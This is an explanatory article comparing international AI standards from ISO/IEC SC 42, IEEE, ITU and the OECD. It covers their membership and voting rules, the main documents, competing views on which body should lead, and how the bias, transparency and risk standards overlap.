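# International AI standards: ISO/IEC compared with IEEE, ITU and the OECD

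## What ISO/IEC, IEEE, ITU and the OECD each publish on AI

International AI standards set out agreed terms, methods and requirements for people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards and share a committee on AI called SC 42. IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers, publishes standards through its standards arm, IEEE SA. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, issues technical Recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, publishes AI principles that governments sign up to.

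These bodies work quite differently, though policy papers often mention them together. Countries vote in ISO and IEC, an individual engineer can vote in IEEE, and only governments adopt an OECD text. The differences matter for the disputed questions of whether the bodies duplicate one another's work and whether they compete.

### Principles, standards and laws

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, defines a standard as a document that sets out requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Voluntary organisations with fixed rules of procedure write standards and review them regularly, then revise, confirm or withdraw them.

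Risk management shows how a standard differs from a principle and from a law. Under the OECD's principles, everyone who develops or operates an AI system should manage risk systematically at each phase of the system's life, but the principles don't specify which risks to record, who signs off on them or when to review them. ISO/IEC 23894, a standard, gives guidance on how to manage risk. The EU AI Act, a law, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system once its high-risk rules apply, and providers that don't will face a penalty.

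A standard can acquire some of a law's force. If a government department writes ISO/IEC 42001 into a tender, for instance, the winning supplier has to meet it. Lawmakers can also refer to a standard as one way of meeting a legal duty, but, as ICC points out, the standard cannot add to the duty itself.

In ISO, IEC and IEEE documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An auditor can check whether an organisation has met a requirement, but cannot fail it for not following guidance. This is why certificates exist for only a small part of what these bodies publish.

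### ISO and IEC: one vote per country

ISO and IEC admit countries rather than companies as members, and one national body represents each country (ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom, SAC for China). An engineer who wants to work on a draft normally joins through that body. Luxembourg, a small country, had 28 delegates on its national AI commission in July 2026. National bodies can be participating members, which vote, or observing members, which follow the work and may comment. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Each national body has one vote, regardless of the country's size.

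ISO dates the creation of SC 42 to 2017. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, proposed it at a meeting in Vladivostok and is its parent committee. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. It resolved to include societal as well as technical concerns in its programme before the parent organisations completed its ratification that May. Its role is to lead JTC 1's standardisation work on AI and to advise other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields. The advisory work has become large, and SC 42 now has more joint working groups, with committees for areas such as health informatics and financial services, than working groups of its own.

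The committee has also grown quickly. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, gives these figures:

- 40 published documents, eight of them new since the previous plan
- 61 active projects, 17 of them new
- 49 voting and 26 observing members, about 15% more national bodies than a year earlier, with developing countries making up over a third
- more than 800 individual experts

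Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists 44 published standards and 48 under development as of July 2026. The number under development fell by 13 while the number published rose by only four, so publication alone does not explain the drop. Part of the difference may come from how projects are counted, since "active projects" can include preliminary work that a list of standards under development leaves out.

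Five documents come up most often:

- ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI concepts and terms.
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing risk.
- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work.
- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) covers assessing an AI system's impact on people and society.
- ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001.

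Other SC 42 documents carry the letters TS or TR before the number. A Technical Specification (TS) covers material the committee does not yet consider ready for a full standard. A Technical Report (TR), such as the 2025 report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, is purely informative.

Reaching agreement takes years. For ISO/IEC 42001, the meeting records in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) show that SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying one in April 2020 and approved the project itself that October. The standard was published in 2023, about four years after the first step.

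Of the five documents, 42001 is the only one an ordinary company can be certified against. Independent auditors assess the company, and ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. As 42001 is a management system standard, the certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a certified company could still have a model that performs badly.

ISO and IEC mostly sell their standards, so Portail Qualité directs readers to an online shop. In April 2023, however, SC 42 supported a request to make one standard, 22989 on terminology, freely available.

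Organisations without a vote can follow the work as liaisons, which lets them see and comment on drafts. ISO lists IEEE, ITU and the OECD among SC 42's Category A liaisons, alongside the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Category C liaisons, such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, take part in a single working group.

### IEEE: engineers and companies join directly

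Participants can join IEEE SA projects without going through a national body. Some projects give each individual one vote, while others give one vote to each member organisation, such as a company, university or public agency. A final ballot passes if at least 75% of voters return a ballot and at least 75% of the yes or no votes are yes. The IEEE SA Standards Board authorises each project and approves the resulting standard. A "P" before a number, as in P7008, means the board has not yet approved the standard.

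IEEE (2025) counted over 100 AI-related standards in its portfolio. Most are narrowly technical, such as requirements for face recognition, interfaces for deep learning software and tests for image recognition services. Policy discussions of IEEE's standards are usually about the 7000 series, which covers ethical and social questions such as transparency, privacy, bias and accountability.

IEEE's portfolio list shows nine published documents in the series, and the board has since approved three more that the list still marks as drafts. The standards on ethical design (IEEE, 2021) and data privacy (IEEE, 2022) are listed as active, as is 7012, on privacy terms that software can read (IEEE, 2026). In 2026, the board approved a document on emulated empathy in February (IEEE, 2026) and one on AI literacy between June and September (IEEE, 2026).

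| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Handling ethical concerns during system design | Active, published September 2021 |
| 7001-2021 | Testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems | Published |
| 7002-2022 | Data privacy process | Active, published April 2022 |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published |
| 7005-2021 | Employers' handling of staff data | Published |
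| 7007-2021 | Shared concepts for ethically driven robotics | Published |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | Published |
| 7010-2020 | Impact on human well-being | Published (recommended practice) |
| 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Active, published January 2026 |
| 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Published |
| 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI "partners" | Approved February 2026 (recommended practice) |
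| 7015-2026 | Data and AI literacy | Approved by September 2026 |

IEEE calls a document a standard when it contains requirements, a recommended practice when it mainly gives recommendations, and a guide when it only offers options. IEEE 7010 and 7014.1 are numbered like standards, but they are recommended practices, so they mainly recommend rather than require.

IEEE is not obviously faster than ISO and IEC, even though it can skip the national layer. The board authorised the 7000 project in June 2016, and the standard came out more than five years later. The privacy terms standard took from December 2017 to January 2026. The portfolio list still has drafts on children's data (P7004), "nudging" by AI systems (P7008) and the security of generative models (P7018). IEEE also keeps adding projects, including P7022, on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses, which IEEE (2026) dates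 to March. Some of its governance work is numbered outside the 7000 series, including 2863, a recommended practice on how organisations should govern AI, which IEEE (2026) places among the approvals of May and June.

IEEE is more generous on price for AI standards than ISO and IEC. It usually sells its standards, but IEEE (2023) announced free access to selected ones on AI ethics and governance, and readers can download 7000, 7002 and 7012 free of charge. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which gives credentials to people and certifies products on criteria such as transparency, privacy and bias. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 instead assess an organisation's processes.

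### ITU: governments with companies beside them

ITU is the only one of these bodies that belongs to the United Nations, and it has 194 member states. Companies, network operators and research bodies can pay to join its standardisation sector, ITU-T, as Sector Members, and they propose and draft texts in the same study groups as government delegates. Most technical texts go through a quick approval procedure based on consensus among member states and Sector Members. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower procedure in which only member states decide.

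ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. They are voluntary and free for anyone to download. The OECD's main document on AI is also a Recommendation, but it contains no technical specification.

Focus group reports are a second source of confusion. ITU-T sets up focus groups to explore new subjects for a limited time, and people from outside the membership may take part. Their reports are not standards, and a company that cites one as "an ITU standard" is wrongly claiming that ITU members agreed to it. Before the material can become a standard, a study group has to take it up and put it through approval, which the study group may decide not to do. Recommendation Y.3172 (2019), an architecture for using machine learning in 5G and later networks, did grow out of a focus group on that subject.

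AI for Good, ITU's best-known activity on AI, began in 2017 as a summit in Geneva and is now also a year-round programme of talks, demonstrations and competitions, which ITU runs with other UN agencies. Standards bodies meet at the summit, and the president of IEEE spoke on its high-level standards panel in July 2025, but the summit does not approve standards. Launching or praising a document there does not change the status its publisher gave it. ITU has no AI certification scheme comparable to CertifAIEd or those for ISO/IEC 42001.

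### The OECD: commitments by governments

The OECD's member governments, meeting as its Council, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities had done preparatory work on the text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to the Recommendation. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU, in May 2024, and a year later ICC gave a total of 48, made up of the 38 OECD members, the EU and nine other countries. The ideas have also reached countries beyond the adherents, because in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed AI principles drawn from the same text.

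The document contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The five recommendations to governments that follow cover matters such as research funding, workers' skills and international co-operation. The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI is included. On 3 May 2024 it added language on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

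The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, using "standard" in a looser sense than ISO or IEEE would. The OECD says its Recommendations are not legally binding but express a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. The wording suits a political commitment but is too imprecise for an audit. For example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, but the text gives no threshold for what is unreasonable and no method of measuring it. Nobody can be certified against the Recommendation. The OECD also hosts a voluntary reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow a separate G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, but this does not lead to a certificate either.

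Anyone may read and copy the Recommendation for free. Under one of its clauses, governments should promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards" for trustworthy AI, so the text leaves the technical detail to other bodies.

| Body | Who takes part and who votes | Type of document | What assessors can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | National bodies, one vote each; liaisons comment only | International Standards, Technical Specifications, Technical Reports | An organisation's AI management system (42001) |
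| IEEE SA | Individuals or organisations directly, depending on the project | Standards, recommended practices, guides | Products and people, through CertifAIEd |
| ITU | Member states and Sector Members; member states alone decide on policy and regulatory texts | Recommendations; focus group reports are not standards | No AI scheme of its own |
| OECD | Governments adopt; experts advise | Council Recommendation containing the AI Principles | Nothing |

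## The main views on who should set AI standards

No treaty or law names one body to write AI standards for the whole world. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each chose to start work on AI, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should lead. Some favour ISO and IEC. Others want several open bodies side by side, a larger role for ITU, or small alliances that can move faster. The OECD is barely part of this debate because its Recommendation leaves technical standards to others.

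### ISO and IEC should lead

Supporters of ISO and IEC point first to SC 42's broad membership, in which Brazil's vote counts as much as China's. The number of voting members rose from 39 in August 2024 to 49 about a year later. Supporters also cite SC 42's role in advising other committees. A committee on medical devices, for example, can take its AI terms and risk methods from SC 42 instead of inventing its own. Another body could write equally good definitions but could not count on hundreds of ISO and IEC committees to use them.

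Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, made a qualified version of this case. Fort asked how AI safety institutes, government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced AI, could help write standards, and judged that ISO and IEC "may be more promising" than ITU. ITU belongs to the UN, so its work on AI takes place in a more political setting. Fort also cited a 2023 Carnegie Endowment analysis, which reported complaints that ITU's procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals and that some major US companies had dropped out. ISO and IEC are private organisations, and SC 42 had already published 31 AI standards. The evidence against ITU is fairly thin, because Fort repeats a general complaint and does not examine any of ITU's AI Recommendations.

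Fort was nearly as critical of SC 42. The committee works only on what its members propose. It is slow, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, although a committee can start earlier. Readers must pay for most of the standards. The national bodies are general standards organisations, and most lack deep expertise in AI, so they rely on outside experts in their own countries. Fort warned that industry could capture the process.

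A slow process harms some standards more than others. A rule that a company must name someone responsible for each AI system will still make sense after five years of new models, while a test of whether a model can write malware may be out of date within months. Fort therefore thought SC 42 was best suited to terminology and the interfaces between systems, and smaller groups were better suited to safety thresholds and tests. Fort also proposed that AI safety institutes advise their national bodies. That would help with expertise and might limit capture, but it would not speed up the process much, because drafts would still go through the same ballots.

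### Several open bodies should compete

IEEE argues that the people who know a technology best should write its standards, whether or not a national body has chosen them. An engineer may live in a country with no active AI committee, or may disagree with the country's position. In 2012 IEEE joined the Internet Society, the World Wide Web Consortium and two internet engineering groups in a statement called OpenStand. They argued that open bodies should develop standards and that the market should decide which ones to adopt. IEEE has a strong record in networking, where manufacturers around the world use its standards for Wi-Fi and Ethernet.

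It matters for this argument whether IEEE's standards count as international. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, member countries must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. The agreement has no list of bodies whose standards qualify. In November 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it adopted six principles instead, all of them about how a body works:

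- **Transparency:** interested parties in all WTO members can see proposals and results, and have time to comment.
- **Openness:** membership is open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour any supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and do not distort trade.
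- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or overlapping with one another's work.
- **Development dimension:** bodies look for ways to help developing countries take part.

IEEE can use this list to argue that its work is international, because people and organisations from any country may join. The US government has long taken a similar view and judges a body by its process. The EU is stricter, and its 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standardisation bodies. WTO judges have addressed a related question once, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. They ruled in 2012 that a body was not open enough to count as international, because new countries could join only by invitation. IEEE should pass that test more easily, but no WTO ruling has settled its status.

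Fort objects that IEEE is "not truly international" because a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States. A defender can reply that the openness principle concerns only who may take part. This seems to me only partly sound as a legal argument, since the development principle is about actual participation. An engineer in Nairobi is free to join an IEEE working group but needs someone to pay for the time it takes.

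Having several bodies offer rival standards is also hard to reconcile with the coherence principle, under which bodies should avoid overlap. And buyers may be worse at judging AI ethics standards than Wi-Fi standards. They notice quickly when a laptop will not connect, but few can tell which of two bias standards leads to fairer hiring software. IEEE's supporters could still argue that a choice between two open processes is better than dependence on a single slow one.

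### ITU should do more

ITU appeals most to governments that have little presence elsewhere. It has about four times as many member states as SC 42 has voting countries. Its Recommendations are free, and telecoms ministries and regulators already attend its meetings, so a poor country can take part without setting up a new national committee. China's government also favours the UN, which it described in a July 2025 action plan as the main channel for AI governance.

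Member states set ITU's direction at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. The latest was held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 member states present. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that these states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. They also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices for "more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies.

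It is hard to tell how far the Doha decision on AI goes. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the formal record of the decisions, on the last day, but only authorised ITU users can open them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The previous conference, in Bucharest in 2022, adopted a resolution on AI whose title linked the subject to telecommunications and information technology. The public summary from Doha makes a similar link, so the decision looks more like a continuation than a new mandate for AI in general, though the wording of the Doha resolution could change that reading.

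Critics say ITU should not set AI standards beyond telecommunications. Its remit clearly covers a standard for how AI manages traffic on a mobile network, but not one for how a bank uses AI to assess loans. Before Doha, the Internet Society raised a related objection, opposing proposals to extend ITU's role into internet architecture and the management of identifiers, which other institutions already handle.

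ITU's supporters can answer that it has plenty to do on networks alone. In November 2026, ITU and GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, signed a letter of intent on open AI for telecoms (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*). The letter is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet, so it is weak evidence of what ITU can deliver. Supporters who argue this way also give up the larger claim that ITU should be the forum for AI as a whole.

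The US government's objection is more political. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House listed ITU, the wider UN and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It complained that too many of these efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence, but did not call for the United States to leave them.

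Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, took a harder line at the UN Security Council, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. That position makes US support for a broad ITU role in AI unlikely, though it doesn't rule out support for voluntary technical standards, including ITU's.

### Smaller alliances would be faster

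A few organisations that already agree on most things can skip much of the negotiation that slows a global body. Fort compared three possible groups on this basis. One was the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Another added China to the United States, with or without the other signatories, and the last was SC 42's worldwide membership. The ratings are Fort's judgements and not measurements:

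| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 declaration | High | Low | High |
| United States and China, possibly with the signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| SC 42's members | Low | High | Low |

Fort expected outsiders, especially China, to resist standards from the small, rich group. The proposed remedy was for allies to write a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42, which could make it an international standard. This would keep some of the speed, as long as SC 42's wider membership did not reopen everything the allies had settled.

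The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is looking at a version of this idea with South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC). According to TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026), the three signed a letter of intent in Seoul to study an industry-led "AI Partnership Project" that would coordinate standards on security, interoperability and a human-centred approach to AI.

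Their model is 3GPP, the partnership behind the technical specifications for mobile networks from 3G onwards. Regional standards organisations formed it in 1998 so that Europe, Asia and North America would not each develop an incompatible system. Companies' engineers write one set of specifications in 3GPP's working groups, and the regional organisations then publish them as their own standards. ETSI, TTA and TTC are partners in 3GPP, so they know the method well.

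There is some evidence that ETSI works quickly. Its committee on securing AI, created in 2023, produced 17 publications in its first two years, according to ETSI, including baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. However, the pressure to agree on standards is weaker in AI than in mobile telephony. Phone makers and network operators had to agree because a phone that did not work with the network was useless, whereas a company in Seoul can sell an AI system in Paris without sharing a bias test with its competitors. 3GPP also includes American, Chinese and Indian organisations, and the proposed AI project so far has none of them.

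A new alliance could also add to the crowding it is meant to reduce. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, said in the announcement of the letter that regions sometimes have different priorities for AI standards, and that working with the Japanese and Korean bodies could complement existing efforts and focus on standards for specific needs. It is too early to judge whether it will, because the letter created no organisation, chose no technologies and set no deadline for a decision. The three bodies appear to have announced nothing further by early December 2026.

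The other proposal comes from AI companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release and, if needed, slow the industry (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

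Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

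*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives a fuller Chinese-language account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing promises. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work, though some people involved doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger role.

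The case for such a body is that these companies understand their models better than any national standards committee does and could update a test as soon as it stopped being useful. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". People in the industry also worried that developers of open models could be shut out of writing the standards. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the first evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

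The FINRA model, which Hassabis chose, would answer part of this objection if the companies followed it fully. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and most US brokerage firms have to join FINRA. Without government oversight, the planned authority would lack the supervision that keeps FINRA from serving only its members. The authority's enforcement powers are also undefined. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December 2026, but they are still within their own schedule.

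### States compete inside the bodies too

Whichever body leads, governments will still try to shape what it produces. In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, beat a Russian candidate in the election to run ITU. Countries compete less visibly in ISO and IEC, where they propose projects, supply the experts who lead them and offer to run committee secretariats.

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation said that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

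The Chinese wording is more careful. 付 (2026) reported in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* that officials said China had "led" the 29 but "coordinated" work on the 49 through 15 technical organisations. Their examples were also at very different stages. One smart-city standard had only just been approved as a project, while the first part of a series on predictive maintenance for industrial equipment had already been published.

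The total is therefore a reasonable measure of effort, because leading a project takes qualified people and the money to support them for years. The leader also has real influence over the first draft and the order of discussion, but the total is a poor measure of control because ISO and IEC rules require other countries to approve a new project, supply experts for it and vote again on the text. The count also doesn't measure how important each standard is or whether anybody uses it.

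The SC 42 committee had 92 standards published or under development in July 2026. If all 29 foundational standards belonged to it, China would have led just under a third of its standards, but the officials did not say how many do. Adoption would be better evidence of influence than the number of standards led. Fan Kefeng, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that European bodies had adopted one Chinese-led standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as a technical reference for assessing AI compliance.

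### Two questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether governments or engineers should make the final decisions. Much of the rest depends on whether the bodies' documents duplicate one another. Duplicate standards waste the time of scarce experts and confuse buyers, which favours a single lead body. If the documents mostly cover different topics, IEEE and ITU can continue alongside ISO and IEC with few of these problems.

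The views also differ on whether cooperation works. ISO, IEC and ITU have promised to work together on AI, most recently in a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. The case for new alliances, and for ETSI and the AI companies to build something of their own, is stronger if these promises do not change the standards the three bodies write.

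## Whether the documents repeat or complete one another

The most detailed comparison of ISO/IEC and IEEE standards on AI dates from January 2023. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined in *AI Watch* (2023) which IEEE documents could help companies comply with the EU AI Act, then still a draft. They found that IEEE's work mostly complemented that of ISO and IEC. Several of the texts they read have since changed, so their findings are only a starting point.

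### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

The team chose eight IEEE documents. Five were standards, recommended practices or drafts. They covered ethical design, transparency, bias, human well-being and the evaluation of deep learning. The other three were early certification criteria for accountability, transparency and bias, which IEEE later built into CertifAIEd.

Two experts separately read each document and filled in the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They scored the document from 0 to 1 against each relevant article of the draft Act, roughly multiplying breadth by depth. A document that covered half of an article's requirements in half the necessary detail would score about 0.25. The transparency draft scored 0.75 on record keeping, the bias draft scored 0.60 on data governance, and IEEE 7000 scored 0.56 on risk management. Different experts then compared the three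 most relevant documents with the closest ISO/IEC work.

The method made complementary documents easier to find than duplicate ones. In the first round, reviewers favoured documents that filled gaps left by other bodies, and in the second they looked specifically for ways the texts complemented each other. An IEEE standard that only repeated an ISO/IEC one would probably have been dropped before the second round. The scores also measure how well a document matched a draft law, not how much it overlapped with another standard.

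The bigger limitation is age, because many of the texts were unfinished:

| Document | State when the experts compared them | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (transparency) | Draft of October 2021 | Published as 7001-2021 |
| IEEE 7003 (bias) | Draft of January 2022 | Published as 7003-2024 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (risk) | Late draft | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (management system) | Committee draft | Published December 2023 |
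| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (treating bias) | Outline | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 (transparency taxonomy) | Early project | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (explainability) | Draft | Published 2025 |

### Bias

ISO/IEC and IEEE both accept that some bias is harmless, since any system that ranks things has to favour some over others. ISO/IEC calls the harmful kind "unwanted" bias, while IEEE calls it "unjustified" or "inappropriate".

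ISO/IEC TR 24027 and IEEE 7003 sort the causes of bias differently. TR 24027, a 2021 Technical Report, groups them by whether they arise in people's assumptions, the data or engineering decisions. IEEE 7003 groups them by mechanism, such as omission or skew. ISO/IEC TS 12791, which *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) dates to 2024, builds on TR 24027 with techniques for treating bias throughout a system's life cycle.

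Suppose a developer trains a CV-screening model on ten years of a company's hires, few of whom were women. TR 24027 treats this as a data problem, and the developer can look in TS 12791 for ways to reduce it. IEEE 7003 treats it as an omission or a skew, and the developer would work out who is affected, look for data that stands in for sex (such as membership of a women's football team) and justify any bias that remains. One investigation could serve both, but the developer would have to write it up in two ways.

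The texts fill gaps in each other. TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias, a subject that Soler Garrido and colleagues found underdeveloped in the IEEE draft. IEEE 7003 sets out activities and records that an assessor can check, while TR 24027 is purely informative.

However, the overlap has probably grown since 2023. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended IEEE's draft partly because TS 12791 then contained "little more than an outline". Both documents are now finished and cover how to reduce bias across the life cycle, so a developer now has less reason to buy both.

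### Transparency

Transparency is the clearest case of two documents serving different purposes. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for different groups, such as ordinary users and accident investigators. For users, the first levels involve written material and interactive training, and higher ones require the system to explain its decisions. The standard mostly doesn't specify how developers should reach these levels. ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists methods for explaining AI systems and sorts them by purpose, form and technical constraints. A developer could therefore take a target level from IEEE 7001 and look in TS 6254 for a method to meet it.

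That doesn't always work for the higher levels. The draft of TS 6254 acknowledged that, for some methods, researchers did not know whether the explanation reflected how the system had reached its decision. A hiring tool might give a misleading explanation, reporting that it rejected someone for lack of experience when their postcode had lowered the score. Soler Garrido and colleagues criticised the draft for not comparing how mature the methods were. They also noted that IEEE's highest levels went beyond what the draft AI Act required.

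The documents repeat one another more at the lower levels. ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). A company using it alongside IEEE 7001 would describe its system's purpose and limits twice unless it planned the paperwork for both standards together.

IEEE filled a gap in record keeping in 2023. The reviewers knew of no other standard with comparable guidance on logging an AI system's decisions and internal events. SC 42 has since begun a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, so IEEE's may not remain the only one with such guidance.

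### Risk

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, decides which matter and treats those. The standard focuses on risks to the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit or a failed product.

IEEE 7000, which ISO and IEC have since adopted, starts with the people a product might affect. The design team describes how people will use the product, consults those with a stake in it, and identifies and ranks the values involved. It then turns these values into ethical requirements, and the ethical requirements into technical ones. For a hiring tool, fairness to people who have been ill might become a requirement not to penalise career gaps. The team could test this by scoring otherwise identical CVs with and without a gap. An assessor can trace the test back to that value.

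Soler Garrido and colleagues saw IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 23894 as complementary but incomplete. IEEE 7000 mainly covers design and early development, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 covers the whole life cycle but only as guidance. Neither has a detailed catalogue of AI risks with ways to treat them. IEEE 7000 also leaves the choice of values largely to the company, which can follow the process correctly and still give fairness a low priority, as long as it obeys the law.

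A broader survey, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), groups IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards that involve risk management, documentation and human monitoring. They overlap at that level, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages all the AI work within a chosen scope, while IEEE 7000 covers the design of a particular product.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that 42001 manages risk to the organisation and not to people outside it. This seems overstated. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), 42001 also requires an impact assessment where an AI system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of a particular system. SC 42 has therefore moved closer to the subject of IEEE 7000, although an impact assessment does not by itself produce technical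 requirements for a product.

### How the OECD's text connects to SC 42's

The OECD and SC 42 define an AI system similarly but describe its objectives differently. Under the OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives can be "explicit or implicit". ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, describes an engineered system that generates similar outputs for "human-defined objectives". The OECD's original 2019 definition also referred to human-defined objectives, so this difference dates from the 2023 revision.

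Both definitions cover a hiring tool. The difference matters more for a system that learns unwritten objectives from its training data. The OECD's wording clearly includes such a system, while including it under ISO/IEC 22989 requires arguing that choosing the data and training method counts as defining the objectives.

SC 42's documents add most to the OECD's where a principle needs a procedure. The OECD's accountability principle calls for systematic risk management, and clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define a risk assessment process, apply it and keep records. An auditor can ask for those records and refuse a certificate if they don't exist. The two provisions cover the same subject, but that does not prove that SC 42 took the requirement from the OECD.

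The procedure still doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, because under ISO/IEC 42001 the company sets its own criteria. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that the actual limit has to come from context, a contract or the law.

### What the certificates attest

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system. A company usually gets one in this order:

1. It decides which activities to include and what role it plays, such as provider or customer of AI.
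2. It writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks and impacts.
3. It compares its controls with the 38 listed in an annex to the standard, then records which ones apply and why in a "Statement of Applicability".
4. It carries out an internal audit, and senior managers review the results.
5. An independent certification body checks the documents and then how staff work in practice.
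6. If the company passes, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years, with regular checks in between.

The certification body itself has to follow ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) presents as a supplement to the general standard for such auditors.

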